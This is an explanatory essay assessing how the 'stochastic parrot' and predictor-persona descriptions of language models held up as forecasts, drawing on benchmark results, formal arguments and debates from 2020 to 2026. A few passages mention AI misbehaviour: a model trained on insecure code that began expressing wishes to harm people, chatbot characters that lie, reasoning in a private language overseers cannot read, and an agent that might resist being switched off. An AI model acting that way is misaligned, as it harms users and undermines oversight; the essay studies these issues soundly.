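# How the stochastic-parrot and predictor-persona views of language models fared as forecasts after 2021

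## How a description of language models can be graded as a forecast

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Such models run the chatbots and programming assistants that came into wide use in the 2020s. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing they are, and two descriptions have shaped that debate. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together word forms from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The other description treats the model as a predictor that can simulate many characters, or personas, and the chatbot as one of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which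 makes the Claude models, set out this view in full in *The Persona Selection Model*.

The stochastic-parrot and predictor-persona views both describe what a language model is. Neither was mainly intended to predict what models would be able to do years later, and Bender has since denied that the parrot phrase states a hypothesis at all. People still drew expectations from both views, and later systems met only some of them. Whether that counts for or against either view depends on what accepting it committed someone to before the results came in.

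### From predicting text to writing software

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to continue the solution.

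Training applies the same operation to existing text. The model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the penalty −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on whether the text is true or its arithmetic is correct. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can only continue the worked solution well if it has learned to multiply multi-digit numbers. Bender and colleagues start from the same definition, a system trained to predict strings, and conclude that the model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only form. The two sides agree about the procedure but disagree about what a program must acquire to do well at it.

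Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's lines. This works to some extent without further training. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment that just put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Developers then add post-training, which adjusts the model's parameters to bring the Assistant's answers closer to what they want. Some later post-training rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a software test. A coding agent also needs a harness, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns the output to the model as text, and calls it again. A single request can therefore run through many rounds of reading, changing and testing files.

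These steps matter for grading because a claim about one kind of system may not apply to another. A reader commenting on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that sorts the arguments made under the parrot label, holds that the original description was correct for models with only pre-training and stopped applying once post-training was added. On that reading, a coding agent's success in 2025 is little evidence about a claim from 2021. This exemption seems too generous, because much of what Bender and colleagues criticised was taking a pretrained model such as Google's BERT and training it further on a particular task, and they denied that any understanding took place there either. Still, further training on labelled examples differs considerably from training against a software test, so their argument may not extend to the latter.

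### What systems could do in 2020 and 2021

The reference point for writers in those years was GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 could perform tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, given a few examples or none, and GPT-2 mostly could not. GPT-3 beat models built for the purpose on some tasks but not on others, including the language-understanding suite SuperGLUE.

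*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports the figures below. In every row, the model saw worked examples in its input and had no further training.

| Task | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | about half right for the next-largest model |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10% for the next-largest model |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | under 10% for the next-largest model |
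| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | under 10% for the next-largest model |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for college applicants, 20% for guessing |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.44% | no model could do it |

To check whether the model had memorized its arithmetic answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. They also saw errors such as failing to carry a 1, which suggested to them that the model was attempting the calculation and sometimes getting it wrong. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it makes plain copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't show what the model did instead.

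In another experiment, people judging whether short news articles were written by a person or by GPT-3 were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and its longer passages lost coherence or contradicted themselves. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 and other models a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest GPT-3 beat guessing by almost 20 percentage points on average, while most other models scored near chance. Even the best models were well below expert level in every subject.

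So the evidence in 2020 was mixed enough for sensible people to extrapolate it in opposite directions.

### Stated and implied forecasts

Some papers made explicit forecasts. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected much larger models to keep getting better at learning new skills from a few examples. Brown and colleagues were more guarded about their own method, writing that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that another approach would probably have to supplement it. They suggested learning the objective from people, reinforcement learning, or adding images. Bender and colleagues made at least one such forecast, judging in a footnote that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace those written by people. Readers can disagree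 about how to score these forecasts, including what counts as a limit, but they don't have to infer what was predicted.

Most of what people attribute to the two views is of another sort. Take the sentence "a language model does not understand language". Taken alone it says nothing about any test score. To get a prediction out of it one has to add a premise:

1. A language model does not understand language.
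2. Nothing can do well at this task without understanding language.
3. So a language model will do badly at this task.

The forecast in the last line is implied. Bender and colleagues asserted the first line but doubted the second, at least for the tests then in use. They wrote of a large model that might "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Their account allowed for high scores on such tests from the beginning, so a high score does not refute the 2021 paper.

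The same latitude creates a problem for the parrot view. Bender and colleagues also wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is a strong claim if those tasks can be identified in advance, but no result could count against it if the only way to identify them is to see which ones a model passes. They did offer one independent check, which was to remove accidental cues from the test data and see whether the model still scores as well. This makes the claim much easier to grade because it becomes an expectation about altered tests.

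The predictor-persona view also needs extra premises. Perfect prediction of worked solutions would plausibly require the ability to multiply, but a real model, with finite data and finite size, may not get anywhere near perfect prediction. GPT-3 had the same kind of training objective as its successors, yet it got two-digit multiplication right less than a third of the time. The view therefore counts as a forecast of later gains in mathematics only with the added premise that training would push the error low enough.

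### Rules for grading

A claim can be graded as a forecast only if it predates the result. This rule excludes much of the popular evidence on both sides. For example, GPT-3's three-digit addition can still be an objection to the parrot paper's argument, but it cannot count as a failed forecast, because Brown and colleagues had published it months before Bender and colleagues began to write.

The claim must also rule out some outcome. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes at least seven claims that go by the parrot name, and not all of them do. One is that a model's apparent competence is brittle and will collapse when problems depart from the training data, which can be tested. Another is that a model cannot take part in reasoning because nobody can hold it answerable for what it asserts. That claim may be true and important, but it isn't a forecast about capabilities, because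 even perfect exam scores wouldn't count against it. The persona selection model has a similar weakness. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to have human-like intentions, but add that the underlying model's abilities limit how well the Assistant carries them out. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they attribute the error to those limits. That reading is reasonable, but it means the view rules out few possible scores.

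Finally, the claim must differ from what the rival view led people to expect. Bender and colleagues expected language models to keep growing as long as larger size correlated with better performance. The optimists at the GPT-3 workshop also anticipated much larger models. Because both sides expected this, the growth that followed can't show which of them had the better account of what a model is.

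### A worked example with invented numbers

All the percentages in this example are made up. Suppose that people who hold view A think some outcome 10% likely, and that people who hold view B think it 60% likely. If the outcome, E, occurs, the evidence favours B by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

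The outcome favours B over A by a factor of six. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now be at six to one for B. Someone who began at four to one for A should now favour B, but only by six to four. Had the outcome failed to occur, the ratio would have been 90 to 40, or 2.25 in favour of A. If a view's holders gave no probability and its content implies none, the result doesn't count for or against it. Marks and colleagues, for example, say it is unclear whether their account makes any prediction about models coming to reason in a private language that people cannot read.

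A test result is weaker evidence when a forecast is only implied, because the forecast then depends on an extra premise. Suppose A implies a 10% chance of success only if the task requires understanding, and A's holders give that premise a 50% probability. If the premise is false, they expect a 60% chance of success, as B's holders do. Their overall probability of success is then 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%, so success favours B by a factor of only about 1.7. For someone who still believes A, success lowers the probability of the premise from 50% to about 14%. A proponent who responds to a surprising score by concluding that the task didn't require understanding may therefore be reasoning correctly. The response is a problem if the same person treated the premise as certain beforehand, or relies on it again for the next test.

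Two benchmarks of school arithmetic are close to being one observation, so multiplying the factor of six by itself to count both would badly overstate the case. In practice, the calculation mainly helps a grader reason carefully. Both sides argued in words, so a grader can seldom judge more than the direction of the evidence and its rough strength.

### When the founding texts appeared

The two views had very different amounts of evidence to work from. Bender said in an interview, Weights & Biases' *Language Models and Linguistics*, that the parrot paper began with an exchange of messages in early September 2020 and took about a month to write, for an October deadline. In the slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) called it a survey and position paper with no new experiments. The version published in March 2021 lists a model from that year and cites web pages accessed that January, so its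 information is slightly more recent than the autumn draft's.

In September 2022, a writer using the name janus published the essay that popularised the word "simulator" for language models. Marks and colleagues published their account on 23 February 2026. They claim no originality for the idea and credit janus and several others, beginning in 2022. They could draw on more than five years of results that were not available when Bender and her co-authors wrote their paper.

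A description deserves more credit for matching a finding if it came before the finding. Marks and colleagues, for instance, cite a 2025 finding that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. They explain it well, by saying that the training made a malicious character more probable, but they were writing in 2026, when the finding was already known. The match could count as a successful forecast only for an earlier version of the predictor-persona view that already implied it. The stochastic-parrot paper made its claims earlier and with less evidence, which is a reason to be lenient about its detail, but not about anything it ruled out.

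## The stochastic-parrot view and what it implied about later systems

Most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is about subjects other than what language models can do, and its explanation of why a model resembles a parrot takes up about one page out of ten. The linguist Emily Bender wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research group on AI ethics. Bender told Tech Brew, in *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, that developers were rushing to build larger models with little thought for the risks, and that she and her co-authors "wanted to pull together all the risks in one place".

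### What the 2021 paper argued

Bender and colleagues start by citing an estimate that developing one translation model released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also argue that expensive methods shut out researchers without much money and languages without much written text. They object that text from the web overrepresents some groups. For example, OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of US users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

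The parrot passage explains why anyone would trust the resulting text. People in conversation rely on shared knowledge and guess at each other's intentions, and readers do the same with writers they have never met. Bender and colleagues argue that readers carry this habit over to a language model's output and so supply the coherence themselves. They say the output is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any model of what the reader is thinking, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

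The argument is strongest as a point about evidence. If people find meaning in almost any fluent text, then the impression of talking to something that understands is weak evidence of understanding, however good the models become. The claim that these systems have no model of the world is more open to challenge. A program that never conversed during training might still have built some internal representation of the world from what people wrote, and researchers can look for one inside the network. To rule this out in advance, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" relied on an argument that Bender had published in 2020.

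### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out that argument ("NLU" is natural language understanding). They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and what a speaker is trying to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. Intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds, so "outside language" doesn't have to mean physical. The argument then has three steps:

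1. Meaning links language to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. So a language model cannot learn the link.

Bender and Koller add that the amount of text makes no difference. They illustrate this with an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable and a model trained on Java programs but not on what the programs do when run. They also cite studies in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a short time with a speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. These studies are good evidence that children need interaction, but their support for the argument about form is less clear, because television pairs speech with pictures of what people are talking about.

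### Objections to each step

Researchers still disagree about whether text alone can ground meaning. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes the view that it cannot as the most commonly accepted one, whereas *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) reports no agreement in the field.

Some philosophers hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, rather than from a link between language and something outside it. "Unicorn", for example, means something although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue on this basis that nobody can tell from a model's training data or objective whether it has meanings, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Bender and Koller had anticipated this sort of objection and replied that a definition confined to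 structure within language leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. The dispute is largely about how to define "meaning", and one cannot predict from either definition how well a model will perform.

The claim that training data contain only form is more vulnerable. People write about the world, so patterns in their text carry traces of it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the arrangement of colour words inside models trained only on text matches the way people perceive colours. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes an experiment in which such models could extend spatial terms like "left" and "right" to reasoning about navigation. But the traces are uneven. When researchers asked text-only models to rate words, the models' ratings matched people's less closely for sensory and motor features than for abstract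 ones. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the ways they failed as unlike those of any person who could give the definition.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), text contains the relations between concepts but not their perceptual content. A model could learn that orange lies between red and yellow without having anything that corresponds to seeing orange. Even a perfect match in structure might not satisfy a sceptic. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that people who appeal to such matches must still explain how the states of a system confined to text come to be about the world. Bender and Koller accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning". For forecasting, the important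 question is how much a system can do with that reflection.

The same premise also describes later systems less well than earlier ones. Post-training adds human judgments of a model's answers, which raw text lacks. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, say that the scepticism has in some respects proved "prescient", because the most capable models are no longer trained on text alone. Developers did add something beyond text, which fits the view that text was not enough but also means that the argument no longer covers the systems people use.

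Bender and Koller had themselves exempted from their argument about form any models that developers train further on reading-comprehension data, because such data contain information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also granted that a learner able to interpret the unit tests in public code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could conceivably learn what programs mean. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) therefore goes further than the argument it cites when it denies that adapted models such as BERT understand language.

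Formal work suggests that the remaining inference, that the link cannot be learned, holds for some languages but not others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises a proof by Merrill and colleagues that a learner can imitate meaning from the assertions in a text if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value changes with context, the task can become impossible for any program. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that actual language models manage the easier case, but human languages are full of expressions whose value shifts, such as "she" and "here".

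Cheng and Cotterell put a number on what is missing. For an intended meaning *M*, an utterance *U* and a context *C*, they write

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the meaning after someone reads the utterance. The right side splits this into the part that remains even in context and the part that context would have resolved. From this they derive a ceiling on how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance alone. Suppose a Mandarin sentence omits its pronoun and three people are equally likely to be the subject. The uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the ceiling is one in three, no matter how much text the reader has studied.

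The limit is real, but it would apply equally to a person who read only that sentence. Cheng and Cotterell's "context" also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot receives. Their result limits what any reader can learn from an isolated utterance, but it falls well short of showing that a text-trained system cannot learn how words relate to things.

### Bowman's warning against understating what models can do

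Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the core of the form argument but objects to how others used it. He calls its proof "straightforward and convincing" under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but writes that the argument alone yields no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language. Under such a definition, a translation program that consulted a rich internal model of the world for every sentence would still count as working without meaning if it had built that model from text. Other researchers nonetheless cited Bender and Koller as if they had measured the weaknesses of particular models.

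Bowman also criticised the 2021 paper's evidence that models rely on accidental cues. Part of that evidence came from a method that uses weak models to filter a test set. Bowman points out that such filtering can distort scores by any amount, regardless of the skill the test is meant to measure. In the extreme case, a model will score zero on a test made up only of questions it gets wrong, however capable it is.

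This objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the evidence. Niven and Kao had tested BERT on a task about arguments, where it did surprisingly well. They then added examples that negated one part of each original, so that telltale words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Because this method removes a specific cue, the result does suggest that BERT had been relying on it.

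Such a result may not apply to newer models. Bowman gives the example of a reading test that researchers altered in 2017 to fool programs but not people. The best program in the original study scored 39 out of 100 on the altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, yet papers kept citing the old failure as a fact about current systems. In a sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models, the typical model was nearly three years old.

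Bowman worried partly that companies seeing a system work well would have little reason to trust researchers who said it did not understand language, and might then ignore their warnings about harm. He also thought that understating what systems could do might leave governments and researchers unprepared for more capable ones. He did not dispute that hype was a serious problem, and he thought it worst in company publicity and the media.

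### Forecasts that the view implied

Bender and Koller came close to a general forecast when they wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads them as holding that shallow understanding "would necessarily be revealed" by more complicated questions. Neither statement specifies which test or how complicated a question, so a reader has to supply further details to derive expectations about particular later systems.

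| Implied forecast | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Weak results where form gives no cue to the answer | The relevant facts left no usable trace in the training text |
| Collapse on altered or new problems | A system without meaning can only match stored patterns and cannot learn a general procedure |
| No reliable work on long tasks | Errors build up, and the system cannot detect and correct them |
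| Fluent falsehoods that scale does not cure | Larger models and more text improve the wording but not the accuracy, and later training does not help |

The forecast about missing cues is hard to test because it is hard to know which tasks lack them. *From Form(s) to Meaning* notes that the usual benchmarks cannot separate the contributions of form and meaning, so a high score could come from the model using either particular words or a general principle. A fair test needs a task for which someone argued beforehand that text does not contain the answer.

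The expectation that performance would collapse on altered problems had the most evidence. Besides the result on arguments, Bender and Koller cite a study in which BERT appeared able to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned shortcuts such as counting shared words, and it scored significantly below chance on sentences designed to defeat them. They also argue that because people constantly have new things to say, a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a pocket calculator can add numbers nobody has entered before, without understanding them or storing a list of sums. A model might likewise learn a general procedure from text and still lack meaning in their sense. The forecast therefore rests more on the observed behaviour of models like BERT than on the form argument.

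Neither paper discussed programs that carry out long tasks. The closest either comes is the claim that the octopus's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone in contact with the world. One might expect such programs to fail because errors accumulate. If a program gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task, it will complete 100 independent steps only about 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that errors go uncorrected. A coding agent receives error messages, which let it notice mistakes and give it information from outside its training text. Since neither paper was about such agents, it would be unfair to count their success under those conditions as a failed prediction.

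The forecast about falsehoods has a weak and a strong version, which people often confuse. The weak version says that some fluent falsehoods remain at any model size, which is natural to expect when the training penalty ignores truth. The strong version says that scale does not reduce them. Bender and Koller said that the quantity of text is irrelevant to learning meaning, which is a different claim. A model that imitates mostly accurate text could become more accurate as it imitates better. A falling error rate would count against only the strong version.

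Bender and Koller did name one result in advance that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some researchers were training translation programs on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs performed as well as ones trained on translations, it would seem that meaning can be learned from form. They then offered another reading, that accurate translation does not require understanding. They deserve credit for raising the case, but under the second reading, almost no success on a language task could count against the theory.

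### What the authors stated, and how it held up

The explicit claims in the 2021 paper are mostly of another kind:

- Researchers would mistake gains on benchmarks for progress towards understanding, and neglect other methods as a result.
- Readers would take fluent text for the words of somebody accountable for them, and fluent translations would hide errors.
- People with no interest in the truth would use models to write term papers, run social media accounts or fill extremist message boards.
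- Even large companies would probably find it too expensive to retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social attitudes.
- Models would repeat and amplify the biases in their training text, and their output would find its way into the training data of later models.

Only the last of these is mainly about models. The others are about researchers, readers, people who misuse the technology and the companies that build it. High scores on reasoning or programming tests would not refute them, and some of the risks grow as models write better text.

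In slides for a talk in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bender and colleagues reviewed what had changed since their 2021 paper. They answered "No" to the question of whether development had slowed, and listed several models larger than GPT-3, including one from Google with 540 billion parameters. None of these had as many parameters as Google's Switch-C, which the 2021 paper already covered, so growth on that measure was less steady than the list suggests. They answered "Yes, but…" to the questions of whether documentation had become more common and whether people had become more aware of the risks, and "of course not" to whether technology companies had cooled the hype. They gave no answer to the question of whether the public had become better at judging claims that a program understands language.

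There was evidence before the paper appeared that readers could be misled. People had formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, and the judges in the GPT-3 news experiment could barely distinguish its articles from human ones. Bender and colleagues also describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. These cases support the warning about fluency as a description of how people react to text, but they do not show how often chatbots later misled their users. The 2022 slides do not measure this either.

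In slides updated in 2024, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender wrote that these "weren't predictions, they were warnings!" She listed several things that she and her co-authors had failed to foresee, including how enthusiastic people would be about synthetic text and how far companies would present language models as "everything machines". She also listed the pollution of the information that people rely on, though the paper had raised a similar concern, that models would end up training on each other's output.

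## The predictor-persona view and what it implied about later systems

A language model learns from text by a very large number of people who disagree with each other. On the predictor-persona view, a model can predict such text better if it infers from the opening what sort of person wrote it, and a model that can do this can also continue in that person's manner. Critics had counted the disagreement against language models, since text with no consistent viewpoint seemed an unlikely source of consistent intentions.

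### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without labels showing who wrote each one.

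Of the articles the trained model then produced, 31% were consistent with the first group's beliefs and 33% with the second group's. A simple classifier given only the model's internal state partway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first group, the model produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

He concluded that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the model writes next. The second claim matters because a network can contain information it never uses. The model in this experiment has no consistent beliefs across articles, since it contradicts itself from one to the next, but within an article part of its internal state affects the text as an author's beliefs would.

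The evidence from real text was narrower. In 2017 researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing its value made the model write praise or complaints. In a later experiment, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker so that it counted as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas also acknowledged failures, including one in which a version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them as a child.

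### The predictor and its characters

People had made similar observations when GPT-3 came out. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon "that can take the shape of many different agents". In September 2022 janus called the trained network a simulator and the characters and scenes in its text simulacra. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, though a failing grade reflects only on the student. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may reflect the character that one prompt produced, and another prompt might produce a character who answers correctly.

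The word "simulator" has caused some confusion. One reviewer of the essay objected that models solve problems in ways unrelated to simulating the text's author. Defenders replied that janus meant a simulation of text, in which a learned rule repeatedly adds a piece to the text so far. That reply is fair, but in this sense "simulator" describes little more than how any language model generates text. Andreas tested a more substantial claim, that the network represents the character and uses that representation.

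Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot claims to have thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally reveals what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. In their account, a conversation similarly narrows the range of characters the chatbot could be playing without necessarily reducing it to one. They noted that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes, and many later systems can do something like this.

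Shanahan and colleagues also applied the distinction to false statements. A chatbot may invent an answer, repeat an error from its training data while playing an honest character, or play a character who lies. The researchers suggested that invented answers should vary widely when a user regenerates the reply several times, while mistaken ones should stay much the same. A lying character's answers may also be consistent, but they should change with what each listener already knows. This is one of the few measurements proposed in the early literature that could contradict its claims.

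nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, concentrated on the Assistant. The essay's central idea, as one reader summarised it, is that developers began with a character about whom they had specified very little. Models then filled in the rest, partly from what people write about language models.

Marks and colleagues turned these ideas into an account of training. Pre-training gives a model a range of possible characters for the Assistant, some more probable than others, and each post-training example is evidence about which one is right. In symbols, for a prompt *x*, a response *y* and a possible character *c*:

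$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Post-training on a response makes the characters who would probably have given it more probable and other characters less probable. Marks and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation, but they think a strict version, in which post-training does nothing else, is probably too strong for the evidence.

### Whether imitation limits a model to human level

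janus argued that a model trained to predict text need not be limited to human ability, even though people wrote nearly all of the text that early models learned from. A predictor can learn the regularities behind all of its examples together, and janus thought these may support better behaviour than any single example contains. janus gave the example of the Decision Transformer, a program that learned from records of random behaviour and still performed as well as the best methods of its kind.

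Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asked readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A program predicting the entry from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder when the numbers are large.

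Only 24 primes are small enough to be the lesser factor of 8633. If each prime is a single token, a model that guesses evenly among them has a training penalty of log 24, or about 3.2, while a model that can factor the number has a penalty near zero. Training therefore continues to reward better factoring well beyond any human writer's ability. Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and there may be no reader clever enough to predict it. People also revise some passages for days, while a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

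The argument is about what training rewards, and it leaves open how much of that reward a model can obtain. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT models obviously would not factor large numbers. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to its statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" because it compares a task with a level of ability, and most tasks, including chess, have room for more skill than any person has. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky retreated in the discussion to the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. That claim is true, and it is enough to refute the idea that training on human data limits a model to human ability by definition.

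The distinction between predictor and character gives the opposing view a stronger form. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who can predict a person's mistakes and makes them on purpose when she plays that person. A model could therefore be far better than people at some kinds of prediction while every character it plays performs at a human level, because human-level text is what usually comes next. To get better text, a user has to find a prompt that makes it probable, and few documents by people contain examples of it. This argument seems roughly right for a base model, but it gives much less reason to expect a limit once developers reward correct answers directly, regardless of who might have written them. One reviewer remarked in 2024 that the question about models trained purely on human text had become academic, because developers were by then adding machine-written data and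 other kinds of training.

Neither argument included a date or a level of performance. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's argument in 2023 had a reason to reject one supposed barrier, but could still have expected progress to stop for other reasons.

### What janus forecast in 2022

janus's essay went further than the others in describing future systems. Some of what it described already existed.

| Forecast | Wording in the essay | Already known by September 2022 |
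|---|---|---|
| Falling prediction error brings reasoning and code | In the limit, a model must learn "all patterns represented in language" | Models wrote working code, and prompts that elicited step-by-step reasoning improved their answers |
| Ordinary benchmarks understate ability | Treating models as question-answerers "leads to systematic underestimation of capabilities" | Changes of wording had raised GPT-3's scores considerably |
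| Models aim at realism, not truth | GPT "was not optimized to be correct but rather realistic" | Larger models had repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones |
| Better prediction does not by itself make a better agent | Neither network nor characters "necessarily become more optimal agents as loss goes down" | No system of the time tested this well |

The first forecast is bold, but it depends on the error on new text continuing to fall. janus gave two reasons why it might stop falling too early. Some of the necessary predictions might be too difficult for larger versions of the same systems to learn, or the available text might not contain enough information. The passage that mentions code is openly retrospective, because janus rewrites a 2016 paper to show what could have been foreseen then. OpenAI had already released Codex, a model for programming, by the time of the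 essay, so the forecast did not predict the existence of programs that write code. It does deserve credit for its direction and for taking seriously a possibility that many researchers had ignored.

The second forecast had good evidence behind it. Presenting a list-sorting task as Python code had increased GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, and changing the order of the examples in a prompt could raise a benchmark score by up to 30%. janus expected such discoveries to continue. For GPT-3, this is easy to test because anyone can try another prompt. The essay also makes the stronger claim that no benchmark can reliably find the upper limit of what a model can do. That may well be true, but then a low score can never count against the view, because a better prompt might always exist. The later evidence on reasoning addresses whether describing the character as an expert still improves answers.

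Andreas discussed results that illustrate the third forecast. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so a model's answers depended partly on whom it was imitating, as the view would suggest. Still, 42% of answers were wrong even with the Professor Smith prompt. These results came before both Andreas's paper and janus's essay, so neither predicted them.

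Others who held similar views were less optimistic about what models would do. Andreas thought that robust autonomous decision-making would need long-term memory and planning, and that "new modeling techniques will be required" to provide some of the missing abilities. He added that a model can write down intermediate steps, but these use up the limited space for its input. Before GPT-4 came out, nostalgebraist published a post titled *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*. That forecast looks wrong by most ordinary measures, given how soon GPT-4 was running both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. nostalgebraist also noted that GPT-3 could translate between many languages but could not read Morse code, and expected some larger model to manage it, but questioned what grounds there were for a prediction about GPT-4 in particular. This example shows a more lasting problem with the view,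 which suggests that abilities will arrive as prediction improves but gives no basis for predicting when or in what order.

### Reinforcement learning in the early texts

The fourth forecast depends on how developers train the model. janus defined a simulator as the product of training on prediction, and contrasted this training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for the results of its actions. During pre-training, a model predicts existing text, and nobody samples its output and scores the consequences. It therefore has no incentive to make the world more predictable or to prevent people from switching it off, though an agent that wanted to predict well might try to do both. A character in the model's text may want such things, but training doesn't make the network favour that character over its enemies.

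Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the condition this argument depends on. The model produces whole attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts it according to whether they succeed. janus listed reinforcement learning among the methods that might push a model away from simulation, but posed the size and direction of the effect as a question. Shanahan and colleagues also restricted their argument to base models, and warned that after such training the distinction between the simulator and its characters "may start to break down". The success or failure of agents trained this way is therefore little evidence for or against either text.

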